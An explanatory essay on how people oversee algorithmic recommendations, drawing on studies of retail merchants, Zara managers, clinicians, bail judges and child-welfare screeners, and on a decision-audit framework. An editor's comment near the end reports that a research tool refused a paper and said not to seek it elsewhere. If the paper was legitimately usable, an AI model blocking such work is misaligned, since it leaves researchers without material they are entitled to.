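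*Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power to Override* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) found that merchants' overrides of an algorithm's recommendations reduced profitability by 5.77% at a retailer of replacement car parts. The merchants, who manage the product range, overrode 71.24% of the recommendations, according to Grand-Clément and Pauphilet. Overrides lowered profits on mature and declining products but raised them on products whose sales were growing. A possible explanation is that merchants have the most to add to the algorithm when a product has little sales history. George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021) suggests that the retailer could let buyers choose which products to stock and let the algorithm allocate them to stores.

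A newer experiment at a car-parts chain had the opposite average result. *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* (Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, 2025) compared full automation with a process in which merchants could adjust the sales forecasts that went into an inventory algorithm. The adjustments raised profitability by 4.92% on average. It may be better for people to correct a system's inputs than its outputs, but neither experiment compared the two directly, and the algorithms and products may also have differed.

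The newer experiment's web appendix, by Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, is more informative about where merchants should spend their time. It covers 17,476 products and 24 merchants. The fifth of products that had earned the most gross margin the year before accounted for 97.3% of the net gain, while adjustments slightly reduced profits on some low-margin products. Merchants nonetheless adjusted the forecasts for about 80% of established products. Their changes introduced random errors, but removed about 1.75 times as much variance (a measure of random error) as they added, so the forecasts improved overall. A merchant who has information the algorithm lacks can still make a forecast worse if the adjustment is too erratic.

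### Zara's price recommendations

The fashion retailer Zara uses a system that forecasts demand and searches for the prices that will bring in the most revenue during a clearance sale. Company rules limit its choices. For example, a price can't rise during the sale, and a top that started out cheaper than another can't become the more expensive one. *Clearance pricing optimization for a fast fashion retailer* (Caro and Gallien, 2012) reports that the new pricing process raised clearance revenue by about 6% in a controlled trial in Belgium and Ireland in 2008.

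Zara then introduced the system more widely. In countries where it owned the stores, managers had to use the system but could override its prices. Franchise managers could ignore it. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca examined decisions from the winter 2010 sale in 56 countries and found that own-store managers accepted 61.0% of recommended prices and franchise managers 46.4%. Some managers may have intended to set the same price anyway, so these rates probably overstate the system's influence.

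Managers had previously cut prices when they expected stock to remain at the end of the sale, and many still did so. The system's median recommended price cut in a week was zero, while the median cut managers chose was about 20%. In own-store countries, the chance of an override rose by 0.9 percentage points for each extra week that stock was likely to take to sell out. Leaving some stock unsold can bring in more revenue, but a manager looking at a full stockroom may find this hard to accept.

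A heavier workload had opposite effects on the two groups. With each additional price category, own-store managers became 2.6 percentage points more likely to override a recommendation, while franchise managers became 1.5 points less likely. An office therefore can't tell from workload alone whether staff will follow the system or fall back on their old methods.

In 2011 Zara began showing managers the revenue measure that the system was maximising, which had no clear effect. In 2012 it added each manager's figure from the previous year for comparison, and franchise managers' acceptance rate rose by about 9.5 percentage points relative to that of own-store managers. Zara made the change everywhere at once, so this comparison is weaker evidence than a randomised experiment. The rate rose by 15.3 points among the franchise managers who had accepted least and fell by 4.7 points among those who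 had accepted most. Chance could explain part of that pattern, because people with unusually high or low figures in one period tend to be closer to average in the next.

IESE Insight's *How to get managers to heed algorithm-based recommendations* reports that managers who overrode the system more often earned less revenue. But weak demand could make a manager both cut prices more and earn less. The 2008 trial is better evidence that the new process worked, although it doesn't show that every override was a mistake.

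### Fitting the advice to the people who receive it

Alibaba instead changed its recommendations to suit its packers. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting Human Discretion to Adjust Algorithmic Prescription*, found that workers departed from the packing instructions for 5.8% of packages, either because they had a better solution or because the instructions were too hard or too much trouble to follow exactly. The researchers trained a model to predict when workers would switch to a larger box and adjusted the instructions for those packages in advance.

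They then randomly assigned orders to the old or the new algorithm. Among the packages the model had picked out, the share that workers moved to a larger box fell from 29.5% to 23.8%, and average packing time fell by 4.5%. The drop in packing time is the more convincing result, since workers will make fewer changes if the recommendation is closer to what they would have done.

The best recommendation can depend on whether people will follow it. Suppose the claims office can pay an applicant now and check their income six weeks later (plan A), or ask for a payslip before paying (plan B). Plan A is worth 10 if the caseworker remembers the later check and 0 otherwise. Plan B is worth 6 regardless. Plan A is better only if caseworkers make the check more than 60% of the time. If they make it half the time, for example, plan A is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5, which is less than plan B.

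If a missed check did harm, valued at −4, plan A would be worth only 3 at a follow-up rate of one half, and the office would need a rate above 71% to prefer it. But the office should consider making the second step easier before giving up on plan A. In the original example, a reminder that raised the rate from 50% to 80% would make plan A worth 8, so the reminder would be worth sending if it cost less than 2 per case.

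Grand-Clément and Pauphilet study this problem in general. In their model, at each step, a person follows the recommendation with a given probability and otherwise does what they did before. One of their examples could describe doctors who are advised to begin an unfamiliar treatment. The table gives the value of each policy when rewards count half as much with each further step into the future.

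| What doctors do | If their usual next step harms these patients | If their usual next step is better than the system's |
|---|---|---|
| Keep to the old practice | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Always follow the advice | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Follow it half the time at each step | 0.275 | 0.775 |

In the first case, the system's advice leads to situations where the doctors' old habits do harm, and the doctors would have to follow more than 95% of the advice to do better than before. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that such losses can be arbitrarily large. In the second case, the system's advice gets patients onto a good treatment, and the doctors' old habits then work better than the rest of the system's plan. This can happen only if neither the old practice nor the system's plan is the best one available. A trial in which everyone follows the advice would give 0.55 in both cases, so a hospital couldn't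 use it to predict which one to expect.

McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, also argue that designers should model how recommendations affect people's decisions. But adjusting advice this way creates a problem of honesty. Plan A would be better for a caseworker who always makes the later check, but that caseworker would never know it if the screen showed only plan B. The office could show both plans and state that plan A depends on the check. It also needs to keep measuring how often people follow each step, because last year's rate may not apply to a new recommendation.

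### How targets turn a reviewer into an executor

An office can give caseworkers the power to override recommendations but set performance targets that severely limit its use. Suppose 10 of every 100 recommendations are wrong and the office caps overrides at 3%. A caseworker who spots all 10 errors can correct only three without exceeding the cap, so they carry out the other seven and are still recorded as a reviewer.

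A time target can have the same effect without mentioning overrides. Suppose a caseworker has 420 minutes a day to deal with 60 files. Reading each file takes 6 minutes, and overriding a recommendation takes another 22 because the caseworker must justify it in writing. Reading all the files takes 360 minutes, which leaves time for only two overrides, however many recommendations are wrong. In a US lawsuit over nH Predict, an algorithm that estimates how long patients need care after leaving hospital, the plaintiffs allege that an insurer pressed its staff to keep to the estimates.

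Pressure to comply can also be less formal. A recruiting director told Lee and colleagues that once the system had made a recommendation, "choosing something else feels like the decision that needs defending". A crew member at a chain said somebody visited once a week to check that staff were following the scheduling system. Another said staff complied for a while after such visits and then went back to doing what they preferred. These interviews show how an employer can make agreement the easy choice without forbidding anything, though they don't test numerical targets.

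Zara's managers, by contrast, had pay that depended on the revenue they generated, not on whether they accepted the recommended prices. They continued to override the system often, sometimes unwisely. A benefits office has no comparable revenue figure, but it could have an expert re-decide a random sample of files and judge caseworkers on whether their decisions were right. It could also ask for written reasons for some acceptances, so that overrides are not the only decisions that create extra work.

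### What an executor can answer for

An executor can fairly answer for carrying out the action correctly and for reporting signs that something is wrong. In the claims office, this means sending the right letter to the right person, and telling a supervisor if the letter refuses a claim for missing papers that nobody requested. The clerk can answer for failing to report this only if the office gave them someone to tell and time to do it. An executor with some discretion can also answer for how they used it. But a manager who caps overrides at 3% can't reasonably blame a caseworker for a mistake that the cap kept them from correcting.

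Whoever set the objective should answer for the weights, the constraints and the foreseeable effects of following the recommendations, but it may be hard to find out who that was. Bellenguez and colleagues point out that a client may ask for the most productive plan possible, or designers may build in that aim without noticing, by using a standard formula. They also warn that when designers and users divide responsibility, each may assume that a difficult matter is the other's responsibility. If an optimised route exhausts a driver, the designer can say that the company wanted short routes, and the company can say that the software produced this one.

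The organisation can prevent much of this by recording who approved the objective and who must act on reports from the people carrying out the recommendations. A bank employee can be responsible for treating a customer honestly and passing on information about a natural disaster. The customer also needs to be able to reach someone who can see why the system denied the loan and has the authority to change the decision.

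## Having people review recommendations before they take effect

To correct a system's mistakes, an overseer needs skill, time, authority, information the system lacks, and no penalty for disagreeing. An office can appoint an overseer by giving an employee an "approve" button, but the button alone is not enough. In the imaginary claims office, a manager could use existing records to check whether any of the five conditions is missing.

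| What the overseer needs | How its absence shows |
|---|---|
| Information the system lacks | The reasons given for overrides mention only facts the system has already counted, such as income |
| Skill | Caseworkers override often, but an expert who re-decides the files finds the overrides wrong as often as right |
| Time | Caseworkers approve files faster than anyone could read them, and override less when the queue grows |
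| Authority | Supervisors routinely reverse overrides, or caseworkers change the inputs until the system proposes what they want |
| No penalty for disagreeing | Nearly all overrides go in the direction that nobody will be blamed for |

None of these signs is conclusive. A caseworker may approve forty files in a row because the system was right every time. But an office that finds several of these signs together has good reason to doubt that its reviews correct much. Giving overseers information the system lacked is probably the easiest item to forget. An overseer who has only the system's information can still notice a typing error, but is otherwise making the same prediction from the same facts, usually less consistently.

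### Accepting bad advice and rejecting good advice

Automation bias, or accepting a system's output unchecked, leads to two kinds of error. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) calls them omission and commission errors. In an omission error, a person fails to act because the system gave no alert. A caseworker who never checks for missing papers because the system usually flags them risks this error. A commission error is following a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it, such as approving a refusal for excess income when a payslip in the file shows a lower figure.

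Experts make these errors too. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced radiologists rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. It fell less among very experienced radiologists, from 82.3% to 45.5%. The researchers had invented the suggestions, and radiologists might fairly soon stop trusting a real product that was wrong in 30% of cases, so the figures show how strong the effect can be rather than how often it harms patients.

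Training people to expect errors may not be enough. The newsletter AI-Rx describes a trial of 44 physicians who had 20 hours of training in AI. Half of them received advice from ChatGPT with errors inserted in three of six cases. These physicians could accept, change or ignore the advice, but it still drew them towards the wrong answers. All 44 had been trained, so the trial can't show whether untrained physicians would have done worse.

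The opposite failure is under-reliance, or rejecting good advice. In *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis*, five cardiologists read 200 heart scans, half of which showed a severely narrowed valve. An AI system flagged every severe case. The cardiologists misdiagnosed 20.6% of severe cases without the system and only slightly fewer with it. Most of their errors involved a less obvious form of the disease, and these persisted even when the system indicated the right diagnosis. Their readings did become faster and more consistent.

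People can also leave a system unused. Medcalf reports in *AI-enabled stethoscopes show promise for improving diagnosis of cardiovascular conditions* that giving AI stethoscopes to general practices in England's health service did not significantly increase heart failure diagnoses overall, mainly because many doctors didn't use them consistently.

Caseworkers who are told to trust a system less will catch more of its wrong recommendations, but they will also overrule more of its right ones. To reduce both errors, they have to be able to tell which recommendations are wrong.

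### Why better systems are harder to oversee

For a yes-or-no decision, the balance is easy to calculate. Let *e* be the share of recommendations that are wrong, *c* the catch rate (the share of those that the overseer corrects) and *f* the share of correct recommendations that the overseer wrongly overrides. Then

net gain in correct decisions = *e* · *c* − (1 − *e*) · *f*.

Suppose 10% of recommendations are wrong, and a caseworker catches half of them but overrides 3% of the correct ones. In every 100 files, the caseworker fixes 5 and spoils 2.7, for a net gain of 2.3. If the office then buys a better system that is wrong only 2% of the time, the same caseworker fixes 1 file and spoils 2.9, so the review now does more harm than good. The caseworker's judgement hasn't deteriorated, but there are fewer errors to find and more correct decisions to spoil. (The formula counts all errors equally.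 An office that fears wrongful refusals most could accept a net loss in accuracy if the overseer caught enough of them.)

The overseer's judgement may deteriorate as well. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem among industrial plant operators in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate a process because they consider people unreliable, then leave people to handle whatever they couldn't automate. Operators are supposed to take over when something goes wrong, but the machine does the routine work that would keep them in practice. They are also poor at watching for rare events over long periods. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which seldom need anyone to intervene, may need the greatest investment in training.

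In a recent example from colonoscopy, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared examinations that Polish doctors carried out without AI before and after their clinics introduced an AI tool. The share of examinations in which they found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study was observational, so other changes at the clinics may explain part of the fall. Similarly, a caseworker in the claims office who has spent two years approving recommendations may have forgotten how to assess a difficult claim from scratch, and one hired during that time may never have learned.

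Green draws a stronger conclusion from Bainbridge, arguing that agencies adopt algorithms because the algorithms predict better than people, then ask the same people to check the predictions, which is harder than making them. This argument is persuasive for predictions such as the chance of a future crime, but less so when checking is simpler than the original task. For example, a caseworker can see that the office never asked for a missing document without having to predict anything.

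### Judges and risk scores

US courts provide some of the best evidence from systems in use. Before trial, judges in many places receive a score estimating how likely a defendant is to miss a court date or commit a new crime, along with a recommendation that they are free to ignore.

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analyse a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, which Kosuke Imai and others on the team had studied earlier. The trial randomised whether the judge saw a recommendation from a tool called the Public Safety Assessment. The judge then either released the defendant on a signed promise to return or required cash bail. The interim data cover 1,891 cases.

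| | Recommendation hidden | Recommendation shown |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Judge required cash bail when the tool recommended it | 43% | 52% |
| Judge required cash bail when the tool recommended release | 15% | 11% |
| Judge required cash bail overall | 25.2% | 25.6% |

The recommendations changed which defendants had to pay cash bail but hardly changed how many did. They also did not significantly improve how well the decisions separated defendants who would go on to miss court or offend from those who would not. The high rate of agreement is weak evidence of the tool's influence, since the judge's decisions matched 70% of recommendations even when the judge had not seen them. Ben-Michael and colleagues also estimate that following the tool automatically would have been worse than letting the judge decide alone, mainly because it would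 have required cash bail from more people for whom it was unnecessary.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied about 60 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. The judges overrode 18% of the algorithm's recommendations, including more than half of those to detain. The researchers compared each judge's results with what the algorithm would have achieved while releasing the same share of defendants. On average, the judges' overrides raised pretrial misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, while the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges chose their overrides no better than chance.

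These findings conflict less than they seem to. In Wisconsin, the tool recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases and the judge required it in about 25%, so part of the tool's poor results comes from where its designers set the cut-off. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate fixed, which tested only whether judges or the tool better identified the riskier defendants. A tool can rank people well and still recommend detaining too many of them. The studies also covered different places and tools.

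*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) shows why overriding a recommendation isn't necessarily a mistake. Virginia introduced risk scores at sentencing, partly to keep low-risk nonviolent offenders out of prison. A score just inside the low-risk range made an offender 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up than a score just outside it. But judges diverted fewer than half of the offenders the system recommended for diversion from prison, and the researchers found no robust evidence that reoffending fell.

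One reason was that judges were lenient with young defendants, who have high risk scores but whom courts traditionally consider less blameworthy. After courts began using the scores, young defendants' chance of incarceration rose by 4 percentage points relative to that of older defendants. Simulations suggest it would have risen by 15 if judges had complied fully. Anyone who counted only reoffending would record this leniency as error, although the judges were pursuing an aim that the score left out. The claims office should therefore agree on what its overseers are meant to protect before it judges their overrides.

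A score's influence can also fade. Virginia's judges appeared to use their scores less over time. Sloan, Naufal and Caspers (2025), in *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes*, found that a risk assessment policy in a large Texas county reduced pretrial detention by 8.5%, but for no more than two months. An office that evaluates a new system in its first month could easily mistake a temporary effect for a lasting one.

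Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) review this literature in *Man and Machine* and conclude that risk scores have had at most modest effects on judges, with no sign of over-reliance. This is good evidence that automation bias isn't universal. But the finding may not apply to caseworkers, because judges have high status, a tradition of independence and no quota of files.

### What good reviewers do differently

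The two groups of judges in the bail study had similar years of experience and political affiliations, and overrode the algorithm at similar rates in similar cases. But the better judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. The main difference Angelova and colleagues found was how judges used information the algorithm didn't have, such as a pretrial officer's note that a defendant posed a threat to a witness.

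To test this, the researchers built a second algorithm that modeled each judge's decisions using only the facts available to the first. The better judges outperformed the models of themselves, so the extra information must have helped them. The weaker judges did worse than the models of themselves. They gave too much weight to facts that predict little, such as an address in another state, and too little to serious warning signs. They also became more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else had been arrested for a violent crime while on release, but misconduct rates did not detectably improve.

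In a survey, the weaker judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race, and the better ones on mental health, substance abuse and money. Angelova and colleagues suggest teaching judges to concentrate on the useful factors, which seems sensible, though they didn't test whether this works. An office that wanted to keep only its best overseers would need many decisions from each person to identify them, because someone with a good record on twenty overrides may just have been lucky.

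A more encouraging case comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child-welfare workers screen calls about possible abuse or neglect and decide which ones to investigate. A tool scores each call by estimating the likelihood that the authorities will remove the child from home within two years. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examines how workers responded when a technical fault caused the tool to display some wrong scores. Workers were less likely to follow a recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even when an override needed a supervisor's approval.

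The workers had two advantages over many overseers. They knew what the caller had said, which the tool did not use, and they could look up the family's records themselves. The study shows that they resisted many faulty scores, but it does not show that every override was right or that children were safer as a result.

Cheng and colleagues (2022) later examined four years of decisions in the same county. The gap between the shares of Black and white children whose cases workers investigated was 9%, and it would have been 20% if workers had followed the tool alone. In interviews, workers described considering the whole situation and allowing for the tool's limits. The smaller gap doesn't establish that their decisions were more accurate, and the results on accuracy were mixed. Judges elsewhere have widened racial gaps when using their discretion, so whether discretion narrows or widens a gap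 evidently depends on the people and the setting.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. Working together tended to improve results when people were better than the AI to begin with, and to worsen them when the AI was better. This fits the call screeners, who knew things the tool did not. But offices that appoint people to oversee an excellent system may get worse decisions than the system would make alone.

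### Green's case against relying on oversight

Regulators nevertheless rely heavily on human review. BMJ (2026) notes that the US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs before anyone acts on them.

Green examined 41 policy documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, fourteen stress that people must keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input. Green argues that all three approaches assume abilities that people mostly lack. An agency can get around the first by adding a person who approves everything. The second gives people discretion that they tend to use badly. The third usually requires that overseers understand the algorithm and don't rely on it too much. But explanations often fail to improve decisions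 and can increase trust in wrong recommendations, and automation bias persists despite training and explicit instructions to check.

Green's second criticism is that these policies make flawed systems look acceptable. If a government doesn't trust an algorithm to decide without frequent overrides, Green says, it should improve the algorithm or stop using it. Green gives the example of *State v. Loomis*, in which Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a commercial risk score at sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. The court upheld the sentence partly because the trial judge would have imposed it without the score. But a score is useful only if it changes some sentences, so it needs to be good enough to justify those changes, and letting judges keep their discretion doesn't show that it is.

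The second charge is stronger, because an agency shouldn't be able to excuse a bad system by pointing to a reviewer whose effectiveness it has never tested. The first charge is a little too broad. Many of the experiments behind it gave people no useful information beyond what the algorithm had, so they would have found it hard to improve on its recommendations. Green acknowledges that the Allegheny workers overrode many errors but treats them as an exception, although their access to the caller's account may explain their success. The advice to build every relevant consideration into the algorithm is hard to follow when designers can't list the exceptions in advance. For example, a family facing eviction on Friday needs someone who can depart from the usual rule, even if the rule is right for nearly everyone else.

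One reply to Green is to design the task better. Green accepts that this may help and calls its potential an open question, but doubts that it can remove the problem. Green proposes moving the main safeguard from the individual reviewer to the institution. Before adopting an algorithm for important decisions, an agency would have to explain in writing why it is suitable, with evidence that people make better decisions with it and that the planned oversight works. The public would then review this justification, and the agency could not use the algorithm without approval.

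This would put the burden of proof on the organisation that chose the system, which also has far more power to fix it than a caseworker does. But good evidence often comes only from use. A laboratory test could not have shown that the Texas effect would disappear within two months. An agency could seek approval for a limited trial, with permission lapsing on a set date unless the results are good. Institutional review also doesn't replace case-by-case review, because a well-chosen system will still make individual mistakes and someone has to be able to correct them.

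### Ways to organise the review

Offices can ask people to judge a case before they see the recommendation. Designers call this a cognitive forcing function because it makes people think about the case first. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think?*, tested several such designs with 199 participants and found that they reduced over-reliance more than explaining the AI's advice did. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, so an office should expect complaints.

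The method can also make people stubborn. Fogliato and colleagues (2022) had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with AI help. Those who recorded a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI afterwards, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed, they were also less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion. Judging first therefore looks most useful where over-reliance is the main danger, and could do harm where experts already dismiss good advice. Whether or not it improves accuracy, it gives the office a record of what the person thought before the system influenced them, and it keeps the person in practice.

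Showing the system's uncertainty takes less work. A screen might say that a recommendation has a 55% chance of being right, so that the caseworker knows to look closely. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) found that confidence scores helped people adjust their trust from case to case, but that this was not enough to improve their decisions. They suggest that the outcome may depend on whether people have knowledge that can make up for the AI's errors. A warning that the system is unsure about a claim won't help a caseworker who has no other way to find the answer. The stated confidence also has to match how often the system is right. If the system is right only 70% of the time when it reports 95%, the display will draw caseworkers' attention away from the files that need it.

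An office can instead use the system's confidence to decide which files a person reviews. Suppose the system can sort its recommendations by confidence, and the reviewer is again the caseworker who catches half of the wrong recommendations and wrongly changes 3% of the right ones.

| Group | Files | Wrong recommendations | Fixed by review | Spoiled by review | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
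| System is unsure | 20 | 9 | 4.5 | 0.3 | +4.2 |
| System is confident | 80 | 1 | 0.5 | 2.4 | −1.9 |
| All files | 100 | 10 | 5.0 | 2.7 | +2.3 |

Reviewing only the uncertain files nearly doubles the benefit with a fifth of the reading, and the caseworker could spend the time saved examining those files more carefully. Dvijotham and colleagues (2023) tested a more refined version of this approach on past breast-screening records, using a program that learned when to rely on the AI and when to defer to a clinician. In their simulation, it reduced false alarms by 25% without missing more cancers and cut clinicians' workload by 66%. Agarwal and colleagues (2023) studied radiologists and likewise concluded that giving a case to either the AI or a person alone is usually better than giving it to a person assisted by the AI.

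The evidence for dividing cases is promising but comes largely from simulations, in which clinicians don't grow tired or lose their skills. Overseers who see only difficult files might also forget what an ordinary one looks like. And the method fails when the system is confident but wrong, for example because a change in the benefit rules has made its training data out of date. The claims office can guard against this by adding an unmarked random sample of confident recommendations to the caseworkers' queue. It should also let any applicant ask for a review, even when the system's confidence was high, because the applicant may know about a mistake before anyone in the office does. Where the law requires a person to consider every decision, the office can still give the uncertain files more time.

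<!-- Note to the editor: this section leaves out the November 2026 npj Digital Medicine heart-sounds trial (S3), although the brief asks for it. The researcher's tool refused the paper as "not to be used" and said not to look for it elsewhere, which I read as covering the paper itself and not only the nature.com page. If you have clearance to use it, it belongs under "Accepting bad advice and rejecting good advice" and "Ways to organise the review". These works had no page of their own in the bundle and are told from general knowledge, so please check them: Bainbridge 1983; De-Arteaga et al. 2020; Zhang et al. 2020; Buçinca et al. 2021; Cheng et al. 2022; Fogliato et al. 2022; Agarwal et al. 2023; Dvijotham et al. 2023; Vaccaro et al. 2024; Budzyń et al. 2025. -->

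## Having a system audit the decisions people make

In a decision audit, a person decides first and software then checks the decision against written norms. The person has no recommendation to simply approve, so they have to work through the file and reach an answer themselves. Whether they also keep the authority to decide depends largely on what happens when the software flags a conflict between their decision and the norms.

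### Auditing a refusal step by step

Farias and Moratori divide an audit into six parts. Suppose an applicant to the claims office missed the deadline for a hardship payment by nine days, and a caseworker refused the claim on 3 March. A letter showing that the applicant had been in hospital reached the office on 2 March, but the post room didn't scan it until 5 March.

1. Record what was known. On 3 March, the caseworker's file held a late form and no explanation.
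2. List the available actions. The caseworker could grant the claim or refuse it.
3. State the norms. The rules require a refusal unless the file shows a good reason for the delay, such as a hospital stay.
4. Compare the decision with what the norms support. Given the caseworker's file, they supported a refusal.
5. Explain any disagreement. The audit has none with the caseworker, but the post log shows that the office already held a good reason when it refused.
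6. Check that nothing later has entered. The scan of 5 March must stay out of the caseworker's audit, as must anything that happened to the applicant afterwards.

The result depends on whether the office audits what it knew or what the caseworker knew, so the system needs to record both when the office received each document and when it was scanned for the caseworker to open. Using only the date of receipt would put the blame on the caseworker for a delay in the post room, while using only the scanning date would clear everyone. Either way, the office should reopen the claim, because the audit covers only how somebody decided, and the applicant may be entitled to the money even if the caseworker did nothing wrong.

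The list of actions matters because it is unfair to compare a decision with an option the person never had. If the caseworker had been able to write and ask why the form was late, the audit's verdict might have been different. Farias and Moratori also allow verdicts between right and wrong, including "delayed" and "partially justified". The "delayed" verdict would be useful to an office that makes sound decisions three weeks late.

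### The four axioms

Farias and Moratori require any system of this kind to satisfy four axioms. Here *s* is what the decision-maker knows, *a* is an action and *N* is the set of norms.

| Axiom | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Outcome decoupling | The recommendation for *s* is independent of what happens later |
| Epistemic justification | Every recommendation has an explicit justification, open to the decision-maker, from which "in *s*, do *a*" follows |
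| State-based evaluation | The quality of *a* depends only on *s* and *N* |
| Contestability | The person can inspect the justification, challenge it, and choose another action with documented reasons |

Outcome decoupling is too strong if "independent" has its usual statistical meaning. A system that recommends urgent treatment for the sickest patients will make that recommendation most often for people who later die, so its recommendations and the outcomes are related. Farias and Moratori's proof shows only that the later outcome is not an input to the recommendation. That is enough for an audit, and the system can still use forecasts made from what people knew at the time.

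The justification axiom has the opposite problem. Farias and Moratori accept many kinds of reasoning as a justification, including "implicit domain knowledge encoded during system design". Almost any software would meet that standard, because its designers had reasons for building it as they did. Yet Farias and Moratori also use the axioms to exclude black boxes. An office would do better to require that caseworkers can read the rule behind each flag.

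### Scoring a footballer

Farias and Moratori's football system scores how urgently a coach should replace each player:

priority = 100 × (1 − performance) + 0.25 × modifier, limited to the range 0 to 100.

Performance runs from 0 to 1 and ranks a player against others in the same position. The modifier runs from −100 to 100 and comes from rules about factors such as age, tiredness, goals and yellow cards. One rule raises the priority of a forward who is playing poorly and hasn't scored. The rules use fuzzy logic, in which a condition such as "tired" can be partly true. A player with a performance of 0.30 and a modifier of +40 has a priority of 70 + 10 = 80.

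The performance score improves on an older measure that added up a player's contributions and so kept growing as long as the player stayed on the pitch. Suppose a player scores 0.8 in each of nine five-minute periods, then tires and scores 0.2 in each of the next three. The total rises from 7.2 to 7.8, while the average falls from 0.80 to 0.65. Farias and Moratori use the average, so their system can detect the decline.

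The weight of 0.25 is also a norm, although it looks like a technical setting. A teammate with a performance of 0.15 who has scored a goal would have a modifier of −60 and a priority of 85 − 0.25 × 60 = 70, so the first player should come off before him. Any weight below 0.15 would reverse the order. Farias and Moratori chose a weight that lets the rules adjust the performance score without overriding it, which is reasonable, but a coach could reasonably want the goal to count for more or less.

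### One World Cup match

Farias and Moratori applied the system to Brazil's defeat by Belgium at the 2018 World Cup.

| Player | System's score | What the coach did |
|---|---|---|
| Willian (Brazil) | 72.0, fourth highest, just before half-time | Replaced him at half-time |
| Gabriel Jesus (Brazil) | 99.1, second highest | Replaced him in the 58th minute |
| Paulinho (Brazil) | 93.1, third highest | Replaced him in the 73rd minute |
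| Fagner (Brazil) | 100, highest, from the 45th to the 85th minute | Kept him on |
| Romelu Lukaku (Belgium) | 100 by the 35th minute | Replaced him in the 87th minute |
| Nacer Chadli (Belgium) | Below 50 | Replaced him in the 83rd minute because of an injury |

The paper calls Fagner the most significant case and attributes the coach's inaction to status quo bias, a preference for leaving things as they are. As evidence, it cites Fagner's struggles and his yellow card in the 90th minute. But the paper's own axioms forbid using a later event to show that an earlier decision was wrong. Its account of Lukaku has the same fault, because it explains a flag in the 35th minute partly by the fact that he touched the ball only 14 times in 87 minutes, a total nobody could have known at the time.

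The audit also omitted the second step of its procedure. World Cup rules in 2018 allowed three substitutions in normal time, and Brazil used its third to replace Paulinho. The coach therefore couldn't replace Fagner during the last twelve minutes that his score was at its maximum. Before then, he had no obvious replacement because Danilo, Brazil's other right-back, was injured. The system has no input for the players on the bench or the substitutions left, so it can't distinguish a biased coach from one with nobody better to send on.

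Farias and Moratori treat nearly every result as support for the system. They take the three Brazilian substitutions as evidence that it detects decline, and Fagner's case as evidence that it detects risks the coach missed. They even count its failure to anticipate Chadli's substitution in its favour, because it correctly ignored an injury it could not have foreseen. That last point is fair, but it is hard to think of a result that would have counted against the system.

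The match shows that the software can produce a readable score every five minutes and that its scores sometimes differ from a coach's choices, but it can't show that following the scores would have helped Brazil. Farias and Moratori later analysed 25 World Cup matches, with 9,152 scored periods, but adding matches doesn't show what would have happened if coaches had followed the scores. A better test would be to have experienced coaches judge recorded moments without knowing what happened next, or to give the scores to some teams and not others over a season.

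### Whether a decision can have a right answer

Farias and Moratori also claim to prove that, where chance affects results, no function can label decisions "correct" or "incorrect" consistently with the norm. This is false. Let *U*(*s*, *a*) be the norm's score for action *a* when the person knows *s*. Then define

label(*s*, *a*) = 1 if no available action scores higher than *a* under *U*, and 0 otherwise.

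This function labels every decision without using outcomes. For the applicant with missing papers discussed earlier, the expected harms were 1.8 for refusing, 0.4 for granting and 0.25 for asking, so asking gets a 1 and the other two get a 0.

The proof wrongly assumes that scoring the alternatives requires knowing how they would have turned out. *U* scores actions using only what is known beforehand. If it needed those unseen results, the system couldn't recommend anything either. The same paper's audit procedure also relies on labels, since it sorts decisions into categories such as "coherent" and "normatively inconsistent".

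A remark after the proof limits the claim to labels based on outcomes, and this narrower claim is right. Suppose a bet on a fair coin wins £30 on heads and loses £10 on tails. The bet is worth £10 on average, so it is a good one for anyone who can afford to lose. Someone who labelled the choice by the toss would still mark it wrong half the time. Judging a decision by how things turned out instead of by what the person knew is a mistake psychologists call outcome bias.

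Many outcomes together can still show that a norm is bad. Suppose the claims office pays small claims without checking them because it believes that 2% are invalid. The average claim is £150, so skipping the check loses £3 per claim, while a check costs £10. Inspectors then examine 1,000 of these payments and find that 120 were invalid. The loss is therefore £18 per claim, which is more than a check costs, so the office should start checking. The caseworkers who paid those claims followed the norm, but whoever set it relied on a bad estimate.

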